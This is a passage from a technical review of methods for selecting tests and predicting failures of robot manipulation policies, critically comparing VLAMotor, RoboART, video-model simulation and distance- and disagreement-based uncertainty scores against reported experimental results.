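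The gain is also hard to interpret without the pool size. A good ranking has far more opportunity to produce a gain when the top 100 scenes come from a pool of 10,000 than from a pool of 200, so a gain of 6.8 points would be weaker evidence for the score if the pool was very large.

Trajectory coverage, the share of the desk that the target objects cover, rose from 63.75% to 82.68%. On a grid of 100 cells, 100 random placements would give almost exactly the first figure, and about 175 would give the second, so the selected suites spread the objects about as widely as random suites 75% larger. This substantially increases the variety of positions tested but doesn't necessarily increase the variety of defects found.

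### What the comparison leaves open

VLAMotor ranks tests and prunes redundant ones, but Liao and colleagues compared only the complete method with VLATest's random generation. They did not run an ablation, which would have removed one component at a time. The ranking may have produced the extra failures and the pruning the wider coverage. Pruning may also have lowered the failure rate by replacing high-ranked scenes with lower-ranked ones, in which case ranking alone would have found more failures.

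VLAMotor's score measures disagreement with the actions in nearby demonstrations, so even an ablation would not test whether distance predicts failure. Testing that would require another suite, ranked by plain distance to the nearest demonstrations. Ranking by the policy's own confidence would be another useful comparison. RT-1-X and OpenVLA choose among a fixed set of action values and assign each a probability, so a tester could rank scenes by those probabilities without storing any training data.

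A single set of rollouts could settle all of these comparisons. When Keller and colleagues compared uncertainty scores, they applied every score to the same policies, inputs and outcomes. For test selection, this would mean running the whole pool once, recording which scenes fail, and counting the failures each method would have found. At 20 seconds per rollout, simulating 1,000 scenes for each of the eight policy-task pairs would take about 44 hours if run one after another.

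Liao and colleagues also did not count distinct defects, so the 1,108 failures could come from hundreds of defects or from a handful. In the "put on" task, the policies failed 299 of 300 tests, and one general weakness, such as releasing the object too early, could account for most of those failures. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates test suites for robots' object detectors differently, by disabling random parts of the network and checking whether the tests reveal the damage. It uses only tests that the intact network passes, which would leave 92 of VLAMotor's 1,200.

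### Repairing the failures

Liao and colleagues used the failed tests to produce new training data. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model, examined each failure and planned a correction from a library of 16 scripted skills, such as retrying a grasp or adjusting the gripper's width. If the correction failed in the simulator, the model diagnosed the problem and tried again, up to a set number of attempts. The researchers added the successful trajectories to the original training data and fine-tuned each policy on the combined set.

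The fine-tuned policies succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new simulated tests (57%), whereas the original policies had succeeded in 92 of their 1,200 (8%). Success was highest for moving one object to another, at 223 of 300, and lowest for putting one object on top of another, at 112 of 300. Liao and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to the policies' architecture or training. In some, the robot jittered and knocked the target out of place, and in others it moved erratically until the camera lost sight of the target.

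The random baseline helps estimate how much of this improvement could come from the change of test set. RT-1-X and OpenVLA together succeeded in 55.9% of the new tests, which is 46 points above their success rate on the selected scenes and 39.5 points above their rate on random ones. If the new tests were no easier than VLATest's random scenes, the change of test set explains only about 7 of the 46 points.

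The reruns may also have biased the results. To allow for randomness in the simulator, Liao and colleagues reran each test that the fine-tuned policies still failed five times, but they do not explain how those runs affected the totals. If one success in six attempts counted as a pass, a policy that succeeds in a scene only 30% of the time would have an 88% chance of passing.

A trial on a real Franka arm avoids the problem of different test sets by running the original and the fine-tuned π0.5 on the same 80 physical scenes, built to match newly generated simulated ones. The original failed in all 80. The fine-tuned version, whose additional training data came entirely from simulation, succeeded in 46: 15 of 20 for picking up, 13 of 20 for moving, 10 of 20 for putting on and 8 of 20 for putting into. Without results from easy or randomly chosen real scenes, it is unclear whether the original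 failed because the tests were well chosen or because it could not operate this arm at all.

These results are good evidence that the repair process works, but they do not show that selecting tests by distance helped. No policy in the study was fine-tuned on repairs of failures found in random scenes. Random scenes would have supplied almost as many failures to repair, 669 on two policies against 723 from scenes selected by distance. Scripted demonstrations in any simulated scenes, including those the policies already handled, might also have helped as much.

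### Distance against confidence in classifiers

Studies that compare distance with confidence in classifiers have produced conflicting results. Several tested classifiers under distribution shift, where test inputs differ systematically from the training data.

The strongest result for distance comes from *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 selection methods on digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering images. The shifted test sets mixed ordinary inputs with others such as corrupted images, apps from later years or deliberately misleading inputs. Budgets ranged from 50 to 200 tests and averaged 125. Across 22 classification settings, DSA, the distance-based version of surprise adequacy, found an average of 105 mispredictions. DeepGini, which uses only the classifier's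 output probabilities, found 59, and random selection found about 16.

The size of DSA's lead over DeepGini depended on the data. On unaltered digits, each found 61 mispredictions. On unaltered film reviews, DSA found 121 and DeepGini found 64. The type of shift made little difference to which methods did best.

DSA depends on the predicted class as well as on distance, so an input that lies among training examples of dogs but receives the label "cat" gets a high score. LSA, which ignores the label, did only about as well as random selection in the same classification settings. This suggests that DSA's advantage came largely from checking the prediction against nearby training examples. VLAMotor's score uses the same kind of check for actions.

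Li and colleagues found that confidence usually did better than distance. The methods they compared included the ranking step of DATIS, which Liao and colleagues built on, and the margin score, which ranks an input higher when the classifier's two largest output probabilities are closer together. They measured how early in the ranking the misclassified inputs appeared, on a scale where a random order scores about 50 and higher is better. The table averages their results over six datasets and includes DuFP, the method they developed.

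| Test inputs | Margin (confidence) | DATIS ranking (neighbours' labels) | DuFP (both kinds of neighbour information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 | 83.7 | 87.7 |
| Corrupted | 75.4 | 72.2 | 76.9 |
| Half deliberately misleading | 65.8 | 67.0 | 72.4 |

The margin score beat the DATIS ranking on all six corrupted datasets, by between 0.1 and 7.7 points, and in 14 of the 18 comparisons overall. DATIS did better on misleading inputs for three of the six datasets. An attacker designs such inputs to fool the classifier, so it makes sense that its output probabilities would be less reliable on them.

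DSA scored about 50 in this study, no better than a random order, although it had the best results in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used DSA to run the most surprising inputs first, whereas Li and colleagues used it to order inputs so that they covered as many levels of surprise as possible, which puts many unsurprising inputs near the top.

*MetaSel* (2025) found a third result when it compared ten existing selection methods on image classifiers that engineers had fine-tuned on a sample of corrupted images, with budgets of 1% to 10% of the test set. Of the 92 combinations of classifier and budget with medium corruption, DATIS was the best existing method in 27, scores based only on output probabilities were best in 6, and surprise adequacy was best in none. These counts don't show how large the leads were, and the study describes methods that use neighbours as broadly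 comparable to those that use only probabilities. Distance from the training data may also have been less informative here because the classifiers had already trained on similar corruption.

The method that won most often, with 43 of the 92, combined the classifier's uncertainty with the disagreement among five separately trained networks. For the largest classifier, training those networks and the model that combined their outputs took about 130 minutes. Training five extra copies of a VLA with billions of parameters would take far more compute.

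### Which lessons apply to robots

These studies reached conflicting results on classifiers, so using them to choose a score for a robot policy would be unwise. Researchers could at least repeat the comparison on a policy with discrete actions, such as OpenVLA, because it has output probabilities and the demonstrated actions can serve as labels. DSA, DATIS and the margin score all require classes, which π0.5 does not have because it outputs continuous movements.

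In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the nearest equivalents to a robot policy are networks that predict a steering angle. Zhang and colleagues counted these networks' errors at eleven tolerances from 0° to 25° and averaged the counts. With an average of 125 tests, LSA found 45 errors and random selection found 38. A method that chose images to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible found 66. LSA, which measures distance without using classes, therefore helped a little, but much less than DSA had helped with classifiers.

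The same study gives a reason to count distinct defects in robot tests. Like Aghababaeyan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues counted each group of similar mispredictions as one fault. Retraining on part of a group corrected 67% to 87% of the rest of that group on average, but only 16% to 32% of the errors in other groups. DSA found 78% more mispredictions than DeepGini, but only 47% more groups.

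For one film review classifier, DSA found 119 mispredictions in an average of 125 tests, but they fell into only 2.5 groups on average. Random selection found 18 mispredictions in 3.75 groups. With an average of 750 tests, DSA found 610 mispredictions, but still in only 2.7 groups. The group counts should be treated with some caution because, in one Android setting, several methods have more reported groups than mispredictions, which is impossible. Even so, many of the failures behind VLAMotor's 92% failure rate could be similar repeats.

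Inputs that expose many failures can also be poor training data. Adding DSA's selections to the training data of one film review classifier lowered its accuracy on the remaining inputs by 2.5 points, while adding randomly selected inputs raised it by 0.9. Across all classification settings, retraining on DSA's selections lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average, while retraining on DeepGini's raised it by 3.6. Retraining on repaired robot trajectories may have different effects, since each contains many corrected actions rather than a single corrected label. But these results still make fine-tuning on randomly chosen failures an important comparison for any method like VLAMotor.

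Classifier studies also cannot show how much less accurately a score predicts failure when a tester computes it from the opening scene, long before the robot's error. Scores based on the policy's confidence may lose as much accuracy as scores based on nearby demonstrations, because a policy can be confident in its first movement even if the grasp later fails.

Robot outcomes also vary between attempts, whereas a fixed classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time from one starting situation and 20% of the time from another. A score that correctly ranks the first as riskier will still appear wrong in the 8% of single-run comparisons where the policy succeeds from the first and fails from the second. In another 44%, both runs have the same outcome, which gives no information about the order. Running the policy several times from each situation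 and comparing the score with the fraction of failures would measure the ranking more fairly.

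## Predicting success under changed conditions without running the robot

A tester can try to predict how often a policy will succeed after a change, such as new lighting or a different table, rather than which scenes will fail. Averaging over many starting situations evens out the randomness of single runs. Measuring this success rate on hardware requires setting up the new condition and running dozens of trials. RoboART, which Majumdar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, instead estimates the rate from edited camera images and their distances from the training data.

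### Editing images to create new conditions

RoboART starts with ordinary images from the first moment of episodes not used in training. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, alters each image according to a written instruction, such as adding a black bin beside the mat or turning the pink mat blue. It edits the images from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras separately.

The edits vary in quality, so RoboART generates four versions of each image and shows them to a vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, alongside the original. Gemini picks the version that best matches the instruction or rejects all four, in which case RoboART drops the image. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini a shortened instruction because it rejected many acceptable edits when given the full one.

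Image editing can generate tests without a simulator, which can take months to set up for a policy that relies on colour images. But the robot cannot act in an edited picture, and the pictures contain errors. Adding coloured light leaves the shadows unchanged, and an added object can have a different shape in each camera's view. To imitate a change in table height, the model recolours the mat and the program then zooms in on the table, so part of the measured distance from the training data may come from the new colour.

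A tester could check how much the editing process itself shifts the embedding by making an edit that should change nothing, such as recolouring the pink mat in the same pink. If the embedding moved a long way, the distances for real changes would be suspect too.

### From distances to a success rate

For each edited image, RoboART computes the average cosine distance from its embedding to the nearest training embeddings, all taken from the start of an episode. An image counts as anomalous if this distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate under a change is

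$$\hat R = 1-\frac{\text{number of anomalous edited images}}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

The conformal threshold is set from the distances of $n$ unedited, held-out images. Its false-alarm limit is the policy's failure rate in normal conditions. If $R$ is the policy's normal success rate, the threshold is therefore the $m$-th smallest distance, where $m$ is $(n+1)R$ rounded up. With a success rate of 65% and 100 images, $(n+1)R$ is 101 × 0.65 = 65.65, so the threshold is the 66th smallest distance. If 90 of 100 images edited to show a change are above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

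Although far too high for an alarm, the 35% limit matches the share of normal trials in which the policy fails. With this limit, RoboART flags about a third of normal images by design, so its predicted success rate for normal conditions is roughly right whatever the score measures. But the flagged images may not be the ones from which the robot would fail. If flags and failures were unrelated, only about 12% of normal starts (0.35 × 0.35) would have both, but the predicted success rate would still be about 65%. RoboART's accuracy in predicting rates is therefore no evidence that distance can identify individual failures.

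The rule becomes fragile for very reliable policies. At a normal success rate of 95%, the threshold would be the 96th smallest of 100 distances, so it would depend on a few unusual images. At 100%, $m$ would be 101 and no threshold would exist. Any error in $R$ also affects the threshold. Majumdar and colleagues measured $R$ in 30 trials per policy, so their figure of 65% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

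### The hardware study

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two policies for grasping objects. Both learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations that a motion planner had generated under fixed lighting, with the objects on a pink mat. One is a standard diffusion policy. The other is a hybrid policy. It gives a motion planner a single target position while the arm is far from any object, then outputs detailed movements once the arm is close. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of normal trials.

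The researchers chose twelve changes: red, green and blue light; red, green and blue mats; two bins, a laptop and a candle as distracting objects; a person close to the table; and a different table height. They made 100 edited images for each change, then set up the real conditions and ran each policy at least 20 times in each, for more than 500 trials. They repeated the predictions using about 20 real opening images per condition instead of edited ones.

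| Comparison with measured success | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations showed objects in many positions. A person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter far more. It also predicted that blue light and the changed height would harm the standard diffusion policy more than the hybrid. A distance that ignored the policy would give both policies the same score, so it could not have predicted that difference.

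An error of 0.10 is close to the lowest the experiment could have shown. With 20 trials per condition, a perfect prediction of a 50% success rate would still differ from the measured rate by about 0.09 on average, and by less for higher or lower rates. The other policy's error of 0.19 is at least twice what chance variation in the trials would produce on average, though Majumdar and colleagues also describe it as roughly within the noise.

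The rank correlations are uncertain because they are based on only twelve conditions. If the conditions were independent, approximate 95% intervals would run from 0.4 to 0.94 for the hybrid and from 0.2 to 0.91 for the standard policy. But the conditions are related, since three are coloured lights, three are coloured mats and four are distracting objects. A score could achieve a high correlation by ranking these groups correctly, even if it did not distinguish between a red light and a green one.

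### Real images and the choice of settings

Predictions for the hybrid policy were worse with real images than with edited ones, even though real images contain no editing errors. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only a fifth as many real images. Noise in both the 20 images and the 20 trials could produce a mean error of up to about 0.13, which explains much of the observed 0.20 but probably not all.

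For the standard diffusion policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the real images from changed conditions. The researchers therefore entered a success rate of 80% into the rule instead of the measured 65%. With 70 held-out images, this moved the threshold from the 47th smallest distance to the 57th. They made this adjustment after seeing how many images the detector flagged, so the error of 0.21 does not come from a pure prediction. They suggest that the detector may have flagged so many images because there were few held-out images and because this policy's embedding is large, with about 264,000 numbers compared with 512 for the hybrid.

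The results also depend on how many training images RoboART stores and how many neighbours it averages over. These are some of the combinations that the researchers tried with edited images:

| Policy | Stored images | Neighbours | Rank correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 3,000 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Hybrid | 3,000 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | 200 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Hybrid | 200 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
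| Standard diffusion | 3,000 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Standard diffusion | 500 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Standard diffusion | 2,000 | 250 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Averaging over ten neighbours works well for the hybrid with 3,000 stored images but badly with 200, probably because the tenth-nearest of 200 images often shows a rather different scene. But the standard policy's best correlation, 0.75, came from averaging over ten neighbours among 200 images.

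The main results use 5 neighbours among 3,000 images for the hybrid and 10 among 500 for the standard policy. Both settings are among the best in the comparison, which measured accuracy on the same hardware trials. A team applying RoboART to a new policy would have no such trials for choosing these settings, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### Collecting data where the method predicts failure

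Predicted success rates can also guide the collection of new demonstrations. For the hybrid policy, the three changes with the lowest predicted success rates were blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations under each, roughly an hour's work per condition, and continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

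The success rate rose to between 2 and 7 times its previous level under those three conditions, and to between 2 and 5 times under the other coloured lights and mats, for which the researchers had collected no data. A success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts below about 14%, so these multiples partly reflect how badly the policy had done before.

As in the VLAMotor study, there was no comparison policy trained on the same amount of data chosen in another way. The gains extended to conditions the chosen data did not cover, so any varied data might have helped.

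*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison of this kind. Its method trains several policies on different amounts of data for each pair of factors, such as lighting and table texture, and fits a curve to the results. New demonstrations are then collected for the pair with the largest expected gain. One version fits the curve to measured success rates. Another uses embedding similarity, the average cosine similarity between opening images from the target conditions and their nearest training images.

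The table shows success rates after collecting the new data, averaged over three simulated tasks.

| How the researchers chose the new data | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for every factor | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| Only the factor with the lowest success | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Curves from embedding similarity | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Curves from measured success | 61.3% | 68.6% |

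On average, choosing demonstrations by embedding similarity worked better than splitting them equally and about as well as choosing them by measured success, which requires many more trials. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. When the robot had to pull a cube with a tool, 100 demonstrations chosen by similarity gave 73.4% success, compared with 78.5% for an equal split. With 20 demonstrations on the same task, averaging over five neighbours instead of one lowered success from 73.5% to 41.7%, although Zha and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to the number of neighbours. They tested each policy about 4,000 times, so the drop cannot be due to noise in the trials, though it might be due to randomness in training.

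Embedding similarity identified the most valuable pair of factors in two of three tasks with the VLA π0 on a real arm, but it did not always rank the other pairs correctly. It seems good enough to find one dominant weakness, which is easier than predicting a success rate for each condition.

### Recognising a change and predicting failure

RoboART's formula gives the right success rate only if the number of flagged starts that succeed equals the number of unflagged starts that fail, so that the two kinds of error cancel out. The threshold makes these numbers equal in normal conditions, but not necessarily after a change. If harmless new wallpaper pushed every image over the threshold, RoboART would predict a success rate of zero.

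*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) provides data for checking this balance on another policy. It tested OpenVLA on ten simulated LIBERO tasks from 1,400 altered starts, 200 for each of seven types of change: background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's initial pose. The policy failed in 649 of them (46%).

A simple classifier trained on examples of all seven types of change distinguished these altered starts from 500 normal ones before the robot moved, with an AUROC of 0.945 on tasks it had not seen in training. Cosine distance to the nearest normal start, which needs no such examples, also detected many of the changes but was much less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.818.

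Predicting failure was harder. A model that used only the predicted type of change had an AUROC of 0.674. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes, but every type included both successes and failures on every task. A camera change therefore raises the estimated risk but doesn't determine whether a particular rollout will fail.

The classifier flagged 1,184 of the altered starts, and 51% of those failed. Of the 216 it did not flag, 21% failed, so a flag did indicate higher risk. But the classifier's errors were far from cancelling out, because 580 flagged starts succeeded and only 45 unflagged ones failed. Applying RoboART's formula to these flags would predict a success rate of 15%, but the actual rate was 54%.

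This result shows that an anomaly rate can be far from the failure rate even when the detector works well. It is not a direct test of RoboART, because the classifier learned to recognise changes and its threshold did not depend on OpenVLA's normal success rate. The anomaly rates were better for ranking the changes than for estimating how often each would cause failure. The classifier flagged every camera change but only 61% of layout changes, and OpenVLA also failed more often under camera changes.

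Another approach is to learn directly from outcomes. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) runs the policy under a limited set of varied conditions and records each success and failure. It then trains an embedding that places conditions with similar outcomes close together, and a second policy searches this embedding for conditions likely to cause failure. A harmless change of wallpaper can lie close to other successes in the embedding even if no demonstration contained it. The method found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models. But it needs labelled failures, whereas RoboART was designed to work without them.

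### Running the policy inside a video model

RoboART examines only the first image, and Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call its prediction a heuristic. Their successor method, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, keeps the image editing but replaces the distance with a simulated rollout. They edit one overhead image, and a version of the video model Veo 2 generates matching views for the other three cameras. The policy then outputs movements, a second version of Veo 2 generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People watch the resulting video and judge whether the task succeeded.

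The researchers checked their predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot on five tasks. For their best policy, they compared predicted and real success rates under four changes: a new background, a small distracting toy, a large one and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The two sets of rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. With four points, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence on its own. The predicted rates were too low, so the method was better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often the robot would succeed.

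Unlike a distance, video also shows how a policy fails. For example, when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead. However, the video model has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. No published work has compared RoboART and a video model on the same trials, so it is unclear how much accuracy the extra computation adds.

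Results from later video models conflict. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 between success in its video model and success on real robots. *AnyRank* (2026), a study of how to rank policies with few trials, found that existing simulators and video models predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are many and diverse. In one of its comparisons of seven policies, the overall correlation was high, but much of it came from a single policy that performed very differently from the rest. Without that policy, the video model gave no strong ranking of the other six. Evaluators should therefore check whether a high correlation across policies remains high when an outlier is removed.

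### Physical changes that images do not show

Neither distance nor a video model can detect a change that doesn't alter the opening image, such as sand in an opaque mug. In such cases, RoboART predicts the normal success rate, a limit that Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge.

*RoboAda* (2026), which develops a way to adapt policies to unseen physical changes, made the objects in LIBERO 100 times heavier without altering their appearance. The success rate of one model, Cosmos Policy, fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and to 36.8% when the objects were 200 times their normal weight.

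Collecting more demonstrations may not remove the problem. *PhyDEX* (2026) used three identical-looking printed cubes: one uniform, one with a metal insert near a corner, and one hollow, which the robot handled with slippery tape on its fingers. The researchers trained each policy on 300 demonstrations per cube, so the reference set would contain close matches for all three. Even a policy that could sense force succeeded less often with the hollow cube (40% compared with 58%), because the cube slipped during the required throw.

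Contact also makes failures hard to predict, even when nothing about the object has changed. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compared 67 measures computed from recorded episodes with success on a real robot. Five, all related to how smoothly the policy's predictions changed, tracked success at inserting a part, but only within one family of policies. None tracked success at picking the part up. The study's explanation is that grasps fail at first contact, which a recording cannot reproduce. RoboART's task was also grasping, and its opening images come from well before contact, so it can predict grasp failures only to the extent that the visible change causes them.

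Majumdar and colleagues suggest physical simulation for hidden changes, because a tester can set an object's weight or friction directly. But someone then has to build a realistic simulator, which image editing was meant to avoid. For a single property such as weight, a few real trials with loaded mugs may be quicker.

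## Telling hard tasks from hard starting situations

RoboART predicts one average success rate for each changed condition. Choosing test scenes, or deciding when a robot should ask for help, requires predicting which starting situations within a task are likely to lead to failure. A score can rank tasks well without distinguishing these situations from the others.

Suppose a policy fails in 45 of 50 rollouts when stacking bowls and in 5 of 50 when lifting mugs, and a score gives every bowl scene 0.8 and every mug scene 0.2. The score has a high AUROC of 0.90 over all 100 rollouts, but only 0.5 within either task, because every scene in a task has the same score. The score shows only that bowls are harder than mugs, which the tester probably knew already.

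### An experiment that separates the two

Keller and colleagues measured both abilities on the same policies. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, the part of LIBERO with the longest tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. They first trained their policy, SmolVLA, on 1,437 demonstrations of 33 tasks, only three of them from LIBERO-10. They then requested demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks at random, five per round, and continued training after each round.

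They tested the policy before the first round and after the tenth, each time running it three times from each of 50 starting situations per task. Across three policies trained separately with different random seeds, that makes 4,500 rollouts at each stage. They computed every score from the opening observation alone.

Two of the scores, the context head and the decoder head, use kernel variance to measure how well the demonstrations cover a new scene. The main alternative was velocity-field disagreement, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues compute from two policies (*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, 2026).

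### How velocity-field disagreement works

SmolVLA is a flow-matching policy, which turns random noise into an action chunk in steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and distance to move the partly formed chunk. Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same base model twice on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently each time. They then follow one policy from noise to action and, at every step, compute the other policy's velocity at the same point.

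Let $x_\ell$ be the partly formed chunk at step $\ell$ of $N$, let $s_\ell=\ell/N$, and let $o$ be the observation. The disagreement is

$$u(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\lVert v_1(x_\ell,o)-v_2(x_\ell,o)\rVert^2$$

averaged over several noise samples and over both choices of which policy to follow. With ten steps, the weight $s_\ell/(1-s_\ell)$ rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so the last step has almost half of the total weight. The weights come from a theorem in the paper. With exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the sum becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

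Comparing velocities at the same point helps when a task has two good solutions, such as the handle and rim grasps. If we compare finished actions, we may be comparing a handle grasp from one policy with a rim grasp from the other, even though both policies have learned the same behaviour. At a partly formed handle grasp, both policies will continue towards the handle, so their velocities agree. In the experiment by Keller and colleagues, a score based on finished actions had a rank correlation of 0.56 with success across tasks, compared with 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement.

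### Across tasks, a plain count does as well

For each task, Keller and colleagues averaged a score over the starting situations and compared that average with the policy's success rate. They also included a baseline that ignores the images and gives every scene in a task an uncertainty of $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations of that task in the training data.

The correlations in the table are averages over the two stages, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. The AUROC figures come from the later stage.

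| Score | Across tasks: rank correlation with success | Within tasks: AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context head | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Decoder head | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Demonstrations per task | 0.82 | 0.50 by construction |

The distance scores do as well as disagreement across tasks, but the count does at least as well as either, largely because of how the test was designed. Römer and colleagues found that a policy trained without any LIBERO-10 demonstrations failed at all ten tasks, which left nothing to rank, so they added demonstrations of three tasks to create different levels of ability. Keller and colleagues followed this set-up. Before the first round, their policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts on those three tasks and almost always failed on the other seven.

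With such a divide, a score that only separates the three demonstrated tasks from the rest, without ranking the tasks within either group, has a rank correlation of about 0.80 or more. The demonstration count reached 0.94 at this stage. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlations of the three learned scores had dropped from 0.83–0.86 to 0.64–0.69 and varied widely between training seeds.

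Keller and colleagues also checked how closely each of nine scores followed the demonstration count. The more closely a score followed the count, the better it correlated with success, with a correlation between the two of above 0.99 before the first round and 0.94 after the tenth. Even the spread of a single policy's actions, a mainly aleatoric score, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success at the start, because the policy's actions happened to spread more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds, that rank correlation had fallen to 0.15.

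Recognising an undemonstrated task is still useful. When a user invents a new request, there is no demonstration count to check, but a distance score still works because it doesn't need task labels. However, a correlation of 0.77 across tasks is weak evidence that the score does more than recognise undemonstrated tasks.

The count will predict success less well for some policies. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to put a ball in a basket with a real low-cost arm. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, rose from 1 success in 40 with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. π0.5, fine-tuned by the better of two methods, rose from 16 in 40 with 12 demonstrations to 28 in 40 with 25, then stayed near 70% as Cowling added more. Beyond 25 demonstrations, the count would be almost no help in predicting that policy's success. Cowling kept the number of training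 steps fixed, so part of this plateau may come from training too briefly on the larger sets.

Disagreement also tracks task success less closely in some larger policies. Römer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two over 15 rounds of added data. It averaged 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters, and 0.44 for FastWAM, which has 6 billion. Keller and colleagues tested their distance scores only on SmolVLA.

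### Within a task, the scores are close to guessing

To compute the AUROC within a task, Keller and colleagues gave each starting situation a fractional label. A start that failed in two of its three rollouts counted as two-thirds of a failure and one-third of a success. They then averaged the AUROC over the tasks that had both failures and successes.

The decoder head's AUROC of 0.61 has a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.66, so it is better than chance. The intervals for the context head (0.50 to 0.63) and for disagreement (0.51 to 0.60) extend to chance or very close to it. The scores also rank the risk of starts differently within tasks. Before the first round, the rank correlation between the context head and disagreement was 0.81 over all starts, but within tasks it was only about 0.26 at either stage.

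Part of the difficulty is that outcomes are noisy. If we score each rollout 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the scores splits into differences between tasks, consistent differences between starts of the same task, and differences between repeats of the same start.

| Source of variation in outcomes | Before added data | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
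| Between starts of the same task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between repeats of the same start | about a fifth | 44% |

After ten rounds the policy succeeded about half the time, so the total variance in outcomes was about 0.25. Variation between repeated rollouts from the same start accounts for 44% of that, or 0.11. Two rollouts from the same start therefore have about a 22% chance of ending differently, which is twice the 0.11 variance.

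Some of this execution noise comes from the policy. A flow-matching policy draws new random noise for every action chunk, and *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows that different draws can lead to success or failure in the same scene. Small early differences between rollouts can compound. Results also vary on real robots. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten ball placements, the two totals differed by 2 successes on average. The number of heads in two sets of ten coin tosses would differ by about 1.8 on average.

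Noise explains only part of the scores' weak performance. Suppose that half the starts in a task succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Lasting differences between starts would make up 36% of the variance within the task, and variation between repeats of the same start would make up 64%, close to the proportions that Keller and colleagues measured after ten rounds. A score that perfectly separated the good starts from the bad ones would have an AUROC of 0.80. The decoder head's 0.61 is only about a third of the way from chance (0.50) to that maximum.

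The starting scenes may explain some of the remaining gap. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) criticises the standard benchmark for testing policies on their training tasks with changes too small to notice. A distance has little to measure when all the opening images look alike. Yet the starts accounted for 20% to 25% of the variance, which means that the success rate from a start typically differed from its task's average by more than 20 percentage points. Small differences in layout therefore had large effects that none of the scores detected reliably.

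### Adding changes that the robot can see

In a second experiment, Keller and colleagues made the starting situations differ more. They trained new SmolVLA policies on 379 demonstrations covering all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so every task was familiar. They ran each policy from ten starting situations per task, both without changes and under each of 12 changes, such as a reworded instruction, dimmer light or a blank wrist camera. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 3,900 rollouts per training seed.

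All three scores now ranked starts much better within a task. The AUROC for predicting failure was 0.79 for the decoder head, 0.76 for the context head and 0.75 for disagreement. The decoder head outperformed disagreement by a small but clear margin of 0.03 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.05).

The researchers also compared how easily a score detected each change with how much the change lowered the success rate. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for the three scores, but the exceptions are large enough to matter in practice. The mild image noise was detectable but harmless, as noted earlier. Some changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, yet the decoder head detected them only moderately well. A tester who relied on the decoder head would rank those scene changes as less serious than some changes that it detected almost perfectly but that reduced success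 less than half as much.

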